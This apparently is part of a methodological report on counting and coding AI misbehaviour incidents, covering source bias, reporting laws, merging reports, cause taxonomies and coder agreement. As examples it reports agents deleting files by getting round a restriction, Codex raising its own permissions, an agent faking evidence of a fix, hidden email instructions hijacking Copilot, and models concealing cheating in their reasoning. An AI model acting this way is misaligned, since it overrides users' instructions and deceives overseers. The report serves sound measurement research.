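OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour on 16 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that all six cases came from training or evaluation, and that the company promised to disclose such incidents more systematically. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A chart of company-disclosed incidents would therefore jump that September even if no model had changed, while a developer that never searched its records would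 stay at zero.

Safety measures can also lower the incident count. By the time it published the October disclosures, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Its models then could not send false tips during those tests, even if they would otherwise have done so.

Companies can make their counts easier to interpret by publishing how many records they searched, how they chose them and how often the search misses a known case. Outside testers' counts can be even easier to interpret, because the testers know how many tests they ran. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute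 had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But the total number of runs is known, and publication didn't depend on the developer finding the problem.

### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting should reduce a company's influence over which incidents get reported, but only for those that meet the legal threshold. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European and Californian rules.

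| | EU AI Act, "serious incident" | California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control, or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
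| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. The definition in an earlier version would have required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

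The EU definition covers harm that has already happened, whereas California's clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt. That clause is the closest any of these laws comes to the Observatory's subject, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer, and it excludes behaviour during evaluations designed to elicit such deception. It would not cover Claude Opus 4.6 telling a user that it had saved files it hadn't saved, because the model deceived a customer and created no catastrophic risk. California's definition would not cover the false police tip either, since the tip injured nobody and, on the published facts, involved no deception of Anthropic. The EU's duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, which excludes many general coding agents.

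Legal duties can also lead to over-reporting. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed to them. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the disclosures then became less predictive of later breaches. A company that fears a penalty for failing to report an AI incident may similarly send regulators borderline cases.

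Public datasets may gain little from these reporting duties. The EU law requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and California's reports also go to government offices. Compilers outside government will see only what officials release. If officials begin publishing reports, the dataset should record when each duty took effect and when publication started, because either could cause a sudden increase in recorded incidents.

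### Fields that make source bias measurable

Compilers can't remove these biases, but they can record enough about each report for users to detect them. Five fields hold most of the information users need. They are recorded for each report rather than each incident, because one incident may have several reports. The false police tip shows what they would contain.

| Field | Entry for Fortune's story | What it helps users check |
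|---|---|---|
| Source type | News | Whether growth comes from one kind of source |
| Original informant | Anthropic | Whether several reports are really independent |
| Language | English | Whether the dataset overlooks other countries |
| Publication date | 10 October 2026 | How long incidents take to surface |
| Search that found it | The exact query, or the name of the person who submitted it | Whether a new search raised the count |

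The original informant is the person or organisation that first made the event known. Fortune, The Straits Times and Bot Mutiny all covered the false tip, and the Philadelphia police issued a statement, but all four depend on Anthropic's decision to disclose, because the police learned about the tip from Anthropic. The police did confirm from their own records that the tip existed, and a separate field could note that kind of corroboration.

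The AI Incident Database stores the author, publication date and submitter of each report. Under its guide, editors should also use their judgement to consider whether a source is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator or a journalist, but the database has no field for this. Adding one would make it possible to plot incidents disclosed by companies separately from those noticed by users. If only the number of company disclosures rises in September 2026, new disclosure practices are a more likely explanation than a change in the models.

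Compilers should keep every report of an incident, including those that add no new facts. Since 2012, the Social Conflict Analysis Database has recorded whether the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse or both covered each event. Researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many events both agencies missed, but a dataset that cites only the best source for each incident doesn't record that overlap.

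The search field matters most when compilers change their methods. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit reports, so one enthusiastic new volunteer could noticeably raise a month's total. If each report includes the submitter's name or the exact query, a user can remove the incidents that only the new volunteer or the new query found and compare the months again.

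## What counts as one incident

Suppose a company updates its coding agent, and the new version deletes files that users told it to leave alone. This happens at three customer companies, and at one of them on two separate days. Employees and onlookers write twelve posts about the deletions, and a technology site publishes one article. The number of rows this adds to a dataset depends on the unit of observation, which is what each row represents.

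| Unit | Rows | What a rising count would show |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 13 | People wrote more about deletions |
| Company-day | 4 | Deletions hit more companies or went on for longer |
| Company | 3 | Deletions hit more companies |
| Update | 1 | The developer released more faulty updates |

Each of these counts is correct for some purpose. But if coders switch from counting companies to counting company-days, the total for the same episode rises by a third, even though there were no additional deletions.

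### How conflict researchers split and join events

ACLED's *How are events disaggregated* treats two incidents as separate events if they differ in time, place, actors or type of violence, and as one event otherwise. The unit of time is the day, but for a protest reported to have lasted three months, ACLED's coders enter only the days on which a source describes activity.

The rule can produce surprising counts. ACLED (2026) counts four air strikes on one target in a day as one event, but strikes on four different places as four events. It also treats some cities as a single place and divides others into neighbourhoods, so strikes on five neighbourhoods in a day are one event in the first kind of city and five in the second. Compilers of AI incident data would have the same problem if they treated some banks as a single organisation and divided others into subsidiaries.

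ACLED ranks types of event so that coders don't enter one clash several times. If soldiers exchange fire with an armed group, someone throws a grenade and others loot a shop, the coders record a battle and mention the rest only in the notes. With a similar ranking for AI incidents, coders would enter one row when an agent deletes a folder and later denies it. But if deletion ranked above denial, anyone counting denials would miss this one.

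The Uppsala coders also tie each event to one place. According to Högbladh, if a source gives a single death toll for several places, the data system creates an event for each place and divides the deaths as evenly as possible. A total of twelve deaths across three named villages becomes three events with four deaths each. If the source had named only the district, the same deaths would be one event.

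The faulty update counts as four events under ACLED's rule. It also counts as four under the Uppsala rule if the reports date the two days of deletions separately, but as three if they date the deletions only to "last week".

Coders at both projects combine reports of the same event by hand. Software that processes each news story separately can enter an event again whenever another newspaper reprints the story. Repeated coverage therefore inflates machine-coded data such as GDELT, most of all for events that interest the press. Högbladh also notes that in most machine-coded datasets, an event is one action between two actors, such as a threat or an attack, so a single incident can produce several rows even without duplicates.

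### Variants and campaigns

Editors of the AI Incident Database treat later developments as part of the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident. A lawsuit, a recall or an apology doesn't start a new one either.

A variant is a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. The deletions at the second and third companies would qualify. But Atherton and McGregor let editors open a new incident if treating a repeat as a variant would obscure differences in actors, places or institutional responses. The faulty update could therefore appear as one incident with two variants or as three incidents, depending on the editor. If nobody knows which system deleted the files at one company, the guide advises editors to link the events as "related" instead.

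A coordinated campaign can be a single incident if the same people use the same tools against the same targets for one purpose. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if sources document it independently and people would find a separate record useful. For example, editors might record a campaign of fake investment videos and also the case of one pensioner who lost her savings to it. Having both records helps people searching the database, but a total that includes both counts the pensioner's loss twice, so analysts adding up incidents need to exclude either the campaigns or the events within them.

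### Which date to use

Atherton and McGregor rank the possible dates for an incident, and editors use the first one they can establish:

1. The date of the harmful event
2. The date harm first occurred, if the episode is continuing
3. The earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. The first public report of the harm
6. The publication date of the source used to open the record

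Using the date a database listed an incident under, rather than the date the harm began, can change the incident's date by months. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the two dates where they knew both. The listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by at least 485 days for a quarter of the incidents. They could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

Vague dates cause a smaller problem. When only the year of a harm is known, Allmendinger and colleagues date it 1 January, which, as they point out, raises the first-quarter count. ACLED's coders use the middle of the week or month. The Uppsala coders record the earliest and latest possible dates and a precision code. This is the best of the three methods because users can exclude the vague cases or spread them over the period.

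One Uppsala rule would work badly for AI incidents. When a source gives no date for an event, the coders assume it happened within three days of the report. That is reasonable for news agency reports on a war, but a lawsuit about a chatbot may describe harm from two years earlier.

### How the Observatory merged its reports

The Loss of Control Observatory reduced 895 credible reports to 698 incidents in three stages, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe in an appendix.

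In the first stage, software compared the short summaries that Claude had written of each post, giving more weight to words and two-word phrases that appeared in few summaries. It grouped posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, which produced 809 groups. Two accounts of the same event would end up in different groups if their wording was very different. The software ignored dates, so two users who lost their files in the same way months apart could end up in one group.

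The second stage joined two groups if both mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data". Their posts also had to fall within 60 days of one another and have an average similarity of at least 0.15. This reduced the total to 690. Duplicates could remain if the product or action was missing from the software's lists.

The second stage could also merge separate incidents, because the 60-day limit applied to each pair of groups rather than to the whole chain. If a deletion in December matched one in January, and the January one matched another in March, all three became one incident. Six deletions by Claude between 27 December and 4 March were merged this way, even though they affected different users, who lost things such as a database, some bookmarks and a Downloads folder.

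The third stage was a review of the groups with three or more posts. It separated the six Claude deletions, split a group of five Replit posts into five incidents, and joined two groups about the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. Overall, the review added a net eight incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call it manual, but their software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. They mention 14 viral incidents in the main text but list 12 groups in the appendix.

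Some of the review's decisions look wrong or inconsistent. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the five Replit posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The round-up isn't itself an incident, so the five posts describe two incidents, plus any new ones in the round-up. The reviewers also treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign that posts described different events, yet they kept together 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory that spanned 90 days. Those posts may all concern one famous accident, or several users may have had similar accidents.

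The appendix gives enough figures to estimate the possible effect of wrong merges. Outside the groups it lists, merging reduced 723 reports to 678 incidents. If all those merges were wrong, the total would rise by only 45 incidents, to 743.

Missed merges are harder to limit. At least 644 of the 698 incidents have only one report, and a review of groups with three or more posts would miss duplicates among them. If people began to post more about each incident, missed merges could also add to the rise in the monthly count.

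The Observatory also scored posts before merging them, so an event with 100 posts had 100 chances to reach the cut-off of 5, while an event with one post had only one. The highest-scoring post then usually represented the whole group, which also gave widely discussed incidents higher scores. Merging first and scoring all the evidence for an event together would avoid both effects, but the software would have to compare far more posts.

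When Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from three databases, they instructed their language model to keep records separate if a match was uncertain. They preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong merge. That is a good rule for an archive, but it inflates the incident count. Compilers could mark doubtful pairs as possible duplicates and publish two totals, one with those pairs merged and one without.

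### A monthly total recorded as one incident

Without a clear unit, a dataset can miscount incidents. For example, the OECD monitor's entry of 29 August 2026 labels a news story about the Observatory's July total as an incident. That row stands for more than 300 events, while other rows stand for one. If the monitor had already recorded any of the July incidents from separate news stories, those incidents are now counted twice.

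The AI-generated explanation on the OECD page cites the "scale and nature" of the incidents as a reason for the label. The scale should have been a warning that this was not a single event. The fields also list psychological harm and harm to the public interest, while the explanation describes injuries and disruption of digital infrastructure.

Conflict researchers often receive totals like this. For example, a government may announce that 29 people died in six days of clashes. If the Uppsala coders can't separate the clashes, they enter one event and mark it as a summary of several. When other reports identify some of the clashes, the coders record those separately and subtract those deaths from the summary. ACLED's researchers investigate a countrywide total until they can break it down, rather than entering it as a single event.

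The OECD could have kept the news story as a report, stored "more than 300" in a field for claimed totals, and added incidents only after somebody had traced the individual cases. An error like this can spread to other datasets. Allmendinger and colleagues screen the monitor's records only for whether harm occurred and whether AI contributed to it. Their grouping rule then keeps round-ups separate from the events they describe, so under the rules as written, a round-up that passes the screening would count as an incident of its own.

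### Linked tables and report-level data

Compilers can avoid committing users to one unit by publishing three linked tables. For the faulty update, they would look like this.

| Table | Rows | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13 | Source, publication date, incidents described, details given for each |
| Incidents | 3 | Company affected, each day with a deletion, precision of the dates, campaign |
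| Campaigns | 1 | Shared cause, such as the version number of the update |

"Campaign" here includes any group of incidents with a common cause, whether or not anyone coordinated them. The dataset must let one report link to several incidents, because the news article may cover all three companies. Users can then count reports, companies or updates directly, and add up the listed days to get company-days.

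The campaign table also helps with statistics. The three companies lost files because of one fault, so their cases are not independent evidence of how often the agent disobeys. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

The details in the reports table are worth keeping after compilers merge the reports. Cook and Weidmann (2019) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that researchers who receive only merged events can't check how a different way of merging would change their results, or use disagreements between reports to study measurement error. Cook and Weidmann demonstrate the gains from report-level data with simulations and with the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, which keeps a record for each news report.

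Suppose three posts about one company report that the agent deleted 400 files and two report that it deleted 4,000. If compilers followed ACLED's usual practice for deaths and took the lowest figure, the incident's row would list 400 without indicating that the reports disagreed. A user with the reports table could see the disagreement, find that both posts with the higher figure relied on the same screenshot, and repeat the analysis with each number. Van Baalen and Höglund (2026) wrote *eventreport*, a package for the statistical language R, to diagnose and merge data of this kind.

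Publishing reports raises copyright and privacy problems. The Uppsala programme lists the name, date and title of each source instead of reprinting the text. The Observatory removes usernames and account numbers before its researchers see a post. Replacing each account's name with a random code would hide people's names but still show when five posts came from one person.

Cook and Weidmann (2022) warn in *Race to the bottom* against automatically choosing the smallest geographical unit the data permit, because finer units increase the risk of misclassifying what happened in each one. Coding by company-day carries a similar risk. If the posts don't show when the files disappeared, coders should leave the individual days blank, and users should count companies instead.

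## Recording misaligned behaviour, its cause and the doubt about both

After grouping the reports of an incident, coders have to record what the AI system did and, where possible, why. In one of the Loss of Control Observatory's cases, a restriction stopped an AI system from deleting some files, so it deleted them another way, against the user's intent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this case twice in one table of examples, once under misalignment and once under goal guarding, which means acting to preserve a goal the system already has. The two entries differ only in the suggested motive.

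A good screenshot can establish that a system deleted files, but seldom why it did so, because several different causes would produce the same screenshot.

### Six explanations for one deletion

| Explanation | What would have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The system took the restriction for a technical fault | The exact wording of the instruction and of the message that blocked the deletion |
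| Lost context | The user's instruction had dropped out of the text the model could still process | The model's full input just before the deletion |
| Poor ability | The system didn't realise that its second attempt would delete the files | The full sequence of actions, and similar mistakes on harmless tasks |
| Hostile input | A web page, email or file contained an instruction to delete | Everything the system read during the session |
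| Operator's prompt | The company running the system had told it to finish tasks without asking | The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions |
| Different goal | The system understood the prohibition but put something else first, such as finishing the task | The same workaround in reruns with the prohibition in plain view, or attempts to hide the deletion |

Users rarely see the operator's prompt. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nobody could have identified that cause from the replies alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had more evidence about the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, because its owner published the prompt, which contained no instruction to behave that way. They still had to trust that the published prompt was the real one.

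Several of the explanations can be true at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to system factors (such as training and the system prompt), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent reads) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an agent, the page is a contextual factor, the weak input filter is a system factor, and the agent's failure to recognise the trick is a cognitive error. Coders should therefore be able to select more than one cause. They also need finer categories than these three, because "cognitive errors" includes both overlooking a fact and pursuing an undesirable task.

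Developers and the companies that deploy their models hold most of the evidence in the table's last column, and they may not keep it for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers under which the two developers normally stored nothing. If an incident comes to light months after it happens, there may be no logs to check.

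EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information does not establish why Copilot would follow those instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's own, or it may have recognised that they were someone else's and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues conclude that only activity logs, the model's written reasoning and Microsoft's internal documentation could narrow down the cause.

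Even a developer with full access to a model may not be able to establish why it misbehaved. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

### Written reasoning and confessions

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can help rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour. In one of the Observatory's cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in a read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Because Codex had just noted the restriction, lost context is an unlikely explanation.

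Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process behind its output, so a line such as "I should conceal this from the user" may not indicate real scheming. They trust observable actions more, and advise extra caution with incidents that depend mainly on written reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning doesn't rule out misalignment either. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it.

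A model's confession is even weaker evidence of why it acted. One agent in the Observatory's data faked evidence that it had fixed a bug and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Another admitted to a "control bias" when its user confronted it. A model generates new text when asked why it did something, and an accusing question makes a confession likely. Coders should record what the model wrote before the act separately from any explanation it gave afterwards.

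The Observatory's coding model records whether a post contains a chain of thought, but not whether the case depends on it. A field with three values would be more useful: no reasoning shown, reasoning shown but not essential, and reasoning essential. Users could then exclude the last group and see how much the count falls.

### The Observatory's score

The Observatory gives each post a single score from 0 to 9 and counts posts that score 5 or higher. The table divides the Observatory's description of each score into two parts.

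| Score | Evidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | No meaningful link to scheming |
| 1 | No credible sign of scheming | Clearly an ordinary error, a misunderstanding or misuse by the user |
| 2 | A claim with no transcript, screenshot or link | Allegedly related to scheming |
| 3 | Some, such as a partial screenshot | Ambiguous, with other explanations at least as plausible |
| 4 | A screenshot or transcript, but incomplete or lacking context | Unusual, with other explanations still plausible |
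| 5 | Clear, but possibly partial or of doubtful credibility | Looks misaligned or covert, but possibly minor |
| 6 | Strong | Clearly misaligned or covert, but limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable | Significantly misaligned or notably covert |
| 8 | Strong and direct | More severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | Unambiguous and verifiable | Serious, clearly strategic and clearly covert |

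The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A fully documented but trivial lie can score 5, and so can a partly documented deletion of a company's database. Most of the Observatory's incidents score 5. A single small unauthorised action can't score above 6, however complete the transcript.

This makes the rising count harder to interpret. If users start posting fuller transcripts, behaviour that would once have scored 4 will score 5 and enter the dataset, and a single score can't show how much of the increase came from better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the scores as a relative guide to which posts deserve further investigation, rather than an absolute measure of severity or likelihood, and a mixed score is better suited to choosing those posts than to counting incidents.

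The researchers made the scoring conservative because they wanted the highest scores to be a reliable guide to trends. Early versions of the coding prompt gave inflated scores, so the researchers told the model to choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and to treat a doubtful case as a mundane error. Before giving a 7 or more, the model had to consider whether a sceptical AI safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy.

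These rules reduce false positives, but they also put "probably an error" and "impossible to tell" in the same low band. The prompt also contradicts itself, because one rule gives every post without a transcript a 0, while the description of a 2 covers such posts. The rule didn't always hold in practice, since one of the published incidents, in which an agent released malicious software packages, came from a post with no transcript.

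Conservative scoring also doesn't keep the threshold steady over time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". They expect lack of ability to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. A score of 5 depends on how plausible the mundane explanations are, so the same deletion could score 4 for a weak model and 5 for a strong one. Both scores may be right, but the number of 5s would rise even if models deleted files just as often.

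### Separate scales

Compilers could replace the single score with four scales.

| Scale | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A claim alone | A complete screenshot of the exchange | A log or an admission by the company |
| Departure from instructions | No clear instruction | One act against a clear instruction | Several steps to get round a prohibition |
| Concealment | None | A false statement about what the system did | Several steps to hide it |
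| Harm | None | Repairs beyond normal procedures | Widespread and lasting |

None of these scales requires coders to judge motive. For concealment, they would write that the system reported saving the files and that the files were not on the disk, without using the word "lied". They would record their views on motive in a separate field.

Rating harm and evidence separately would let users set their own threshold. Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating part of the company's cloud infrastructure, but few details are public. That case would rate high for harm and low for evidence, so it would belong in a study of damage but not in a strict count of misalignment.

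The Observatory has most of this information already. Its coding model rates harm, misalignment and covertness separately for every post, although the Observatory doesn't use those ratings in its threshold for counting incidents. The ratings would need better definitions before anyone relied on them. The prompt doesn't define the levels of misalignment or covertness. It defines seven levels of harm but allows only five answers, so the model can't record a "catastrophic" harm. The researchers tested agreement only on the combined score.

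### Three ways to classify causes

The AI Incident Database hosts a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the taxonomy, which was designed for cases that outsiders know only from public reports. Annotators record the system's goal (such as "Translation"), its technology and the technical causes of its failure (such as "Distributional Bias"). "Goal" here means the task someone deployed the system to do, not an aim of the system's own. Annotators mark each entry "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are less sure, and attach the supporting passage and their reasoning.

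In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the entries were known. That figure overstates how often the technologies and failure causes were known, because the goal is nearly always obvious. Each incident had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes, so if all the goals were known, only about 39% of the technologies and failure causes were.

Annotators also infer causes partly from earlier incidents involving systems with similar goals and technologies. This is sensible when reports contain few technical details, but a wrong guess can influence later ones. A cause that appears in 20 incidents may therefore rest on far fewer than 20 independent judgements.

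The MIT taxonomy uses three fields: entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) developed it in *The AI Risk Repository* to sort 1,725 risks described in other publications, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker later applied it to incidents. It fits incidents poorly because "other" in the entity field covers both risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI and risks whose source is unclear. A coder who knows that a vague request and a careless agent were jointly responsible therefore enters the same value as one who doesn't know the cause.

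The intent field causes more trouble. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. An agent that deletes files to free up disk space may have expected an outcome that its user did not. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* reports that software has tagged about half of all incidents as intentional. Most of that intent probably belongs to people who misuse AI, although the figure could easily be mistaken for evidence of scheming. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, and the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the share of intentional incidents rising each year since 2021 alongside the share that it attributes to humans.

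*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents specifically. Its September 2026 version has 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. A causal-role field records whether the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on the AI's output (36) or someone merely elicited a response (2). Another field records how the event became public, and its label "safety failure" applies only to events that no adversary triggered. Of the 92 events with this label, 87 caused real harm.

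The registry therefore separates hostile input from the other explanations for a deletion, but its core fields don't distinguish a misread instruction from pursuit of a different goal. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so the review doesn't show whether two people would have chosen the same role independently. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious people think agent failures are.

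The three schemes would treat the deletion as follows, assuming it happened in ordinary use and the source mentioned no attacker.

| Scheme | Likely entry | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's task and technology, plus several "potential" failures | Which failure was the real cause |
| MIT taxonomy | AI, after deployment, with intent unclear | Whose intent the field describes |
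| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted, no adversary, real harm | Why the agent acted |

### What outsiders can record reliably

Outsiders can usually record what happened, which product was involved and whether anyone suffered harm. With a complete transcript, they can also record the user's instructions, but seldom much more. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information on whether safeguards worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

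*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes facts that are unavailable to an editor from those that nobody can obtain. A system prompt is unavailable if the company keeps it private, but a regulator could demand it. Nobody can recover destroyed logs. Paeth and colleagues also treat causation as partly unknowable, because it depends on what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Codebooks could have separate codes for "not public" and "lost", so researchers know which cases are worth pursuing.

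A cause field should also name whoever proposed the cause. A coder can record "misread instruction, according to the developer" without endorsing that explanation. The coder's own view belongs in a second field, which defaults to "unknown". Official reporting forms also allow for causes that take time to establish. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters using the European Commission's form first give the likely cause and leave the definitive one to the final report.

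### Fields for doubt

Conflict researchers record doubt in fields that users can filter. In the Uppsala conflict data, the low estimate of deaths is the most conservative figure in the sources, the best estimate is the most reliable one, and the high estimate is the highest figure that coders consider reliable. Högbladh also describes a column for deaths where it is unknown whether the victim was a civilian or a combatant, so coders don't have to guess.

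The Global Terrorism Database has a yes-or-no field for doubt about whether an attack was terrorism. For doubtful cases, a second field gives the most likely alternative, such as insurgency, ordinary crime or a lack of intent. People coding AI incidents face much the same question when an agent may simply have made a mistake.

| Conflict field | How it works | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Low, best and high deaths | Three estimates per event | Three estimates of the loss, such as files deleted or people affected |
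| Precision of place | Seven codes, including an exact location (1), a province (4) and only the country (6) | Precision of system: exact version and settings, model, product, company, or only "an AI agent" |
| Precision of date | Five codes, from the exact day to a range of up to a year | The same codes, applied to the day the system acted |
| Event clarity | 1 for an identifiable event, 2 for a total that coders can't break down | 1 for a single episode, 2 for a complaint such as "it keeps deleting my files" |
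| Doubt about terrorism | Yes or no, with an alternative | Doubt about misalignment, with the likeliest of the other five explanations |

For the deletion that opened this section, the coder would enter "yes" in the doubt field unless the log showed that the prohibition was still in the model's context and that the model understood it. The alternative might be "misread instruction". The case would stay in the dataset, and users who wanted only clear cases could exclude it. Under the Observatory's rules, a coder in doubt lowers the score, which may remove the case from the count.

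Analysts can then calculate how much the doubtful cases matter. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. Of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. Leaving out the flagged records lowered that share only to 32%, but reassigning them to make it as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

The same method would work for counts of misalignment. Suppose a dataset has 100 deletions in one month, 60 of them doubtful, and 150 the next month, 100 of them doubtful. The number of misaligned deletions is between 40 and 100 in the first month and between 50 and 150 in the second. Total deletions rose by half, but the number of misaligned deletions may have fallen.

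## Agreement between human coders

A field for recording doubt is useful only if different coders would fill it in much the same way. To test this, a project has two or more people code the same reports independently and compares their answers.

### Four measures of agreement

| Measure | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Matching pairs of answers ÷ all pairs | A first look, alongside another measure |
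| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe) | Two coders and unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − Σ(w × o) ÷ Σ(w × e) | Two coders and ordered scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do ÷ De | Any number of coders, most kinds of scale, missing answers |

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but doesn't account for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa does, using the formula κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if both coders answered at random while keeping their own proportions of each answer. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding up the results gives Pe.

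Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scores, such as those on the Loss of Control Observatory's scale from 0 to 9. For each possible pair of scores, o is the share of reports that received that pair, e is the share expected by chance, and w is a penalty. Matching scores have no penalty. For other pairs, researchers often square the difference, so the penalty is 1 for scores of 4 and 5 and 36 for scores of 1 and 7.

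Weighted kappa can mislead when a scale has a cut-off, because it weights disagreements by their size. With the Observatory's cut-off of 5, coders who score a post 4 and 5 disagree about whether to count it, while coders who score it 6 and 9 agree. A project with a cut-off should also calculate ordinary kappa for whether each post reached it.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between coders with the disagreement expected if someone pooled all their answers and paired them at random. It still works when some coders have skipped some reports, so it is the natural choice for a volunteer project where a changing group of people code overlapping batches.

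### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders each read 100 reports and decide whether the AI system's behaviour was misaligned.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 4 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 88 |

The coders agree on 92 of the 100 reports. Each coder says yes to 8% and no to 92%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.853. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. Alpha is also 0.46 to two decimal places.

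The coders agreed on 92% of reports, but their kappa is only 0.46 because misaligned behaviour is rare in this sample. A third coder who answered no to every report without reading any would also agree with coder A on 92 of the 100 reports, and their kappa would be 0. If misaligned behaviour were common, with both coders saying yes to 46 reports and no to another 46, the same eight disagreements would give a kappa of 0.84.

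The low figure of 0.46 is a reasonable warning for incident data, even though the other sample also had eight disagreements and scored much higher. At least one coder said yes to 12 reports, and both said yes to only 4. If coder A had built the dataset alone, half of its rows would be missing from coder B's version. Compilers should publish the full table of answers, because readers can't work out this overlap from either 92% or 0.46.

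A sample of 100 is also too small to measure agreement on a rare category. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0.10 to 0.82, so the coding could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers describe their kappa scores using bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977 and called arbitrary. Agreement from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was stricter. He advised researchers to draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, a range that Landis and Koch label "substantial".

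Neither convention depends on how the data will be used. Coding that is reliable enough to show a fivefold rise may be far too unreliable to show a rise of 20%.

### How coding errors bias a count

In *Events Data as Bismarck's Sausages?*, Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011) tested their own data on governance events in UN peacekeeping and found that poor coding produced systematic errors, which could bias researchers' conclusions. Researchers often assume that unreliable coding adds only random error.

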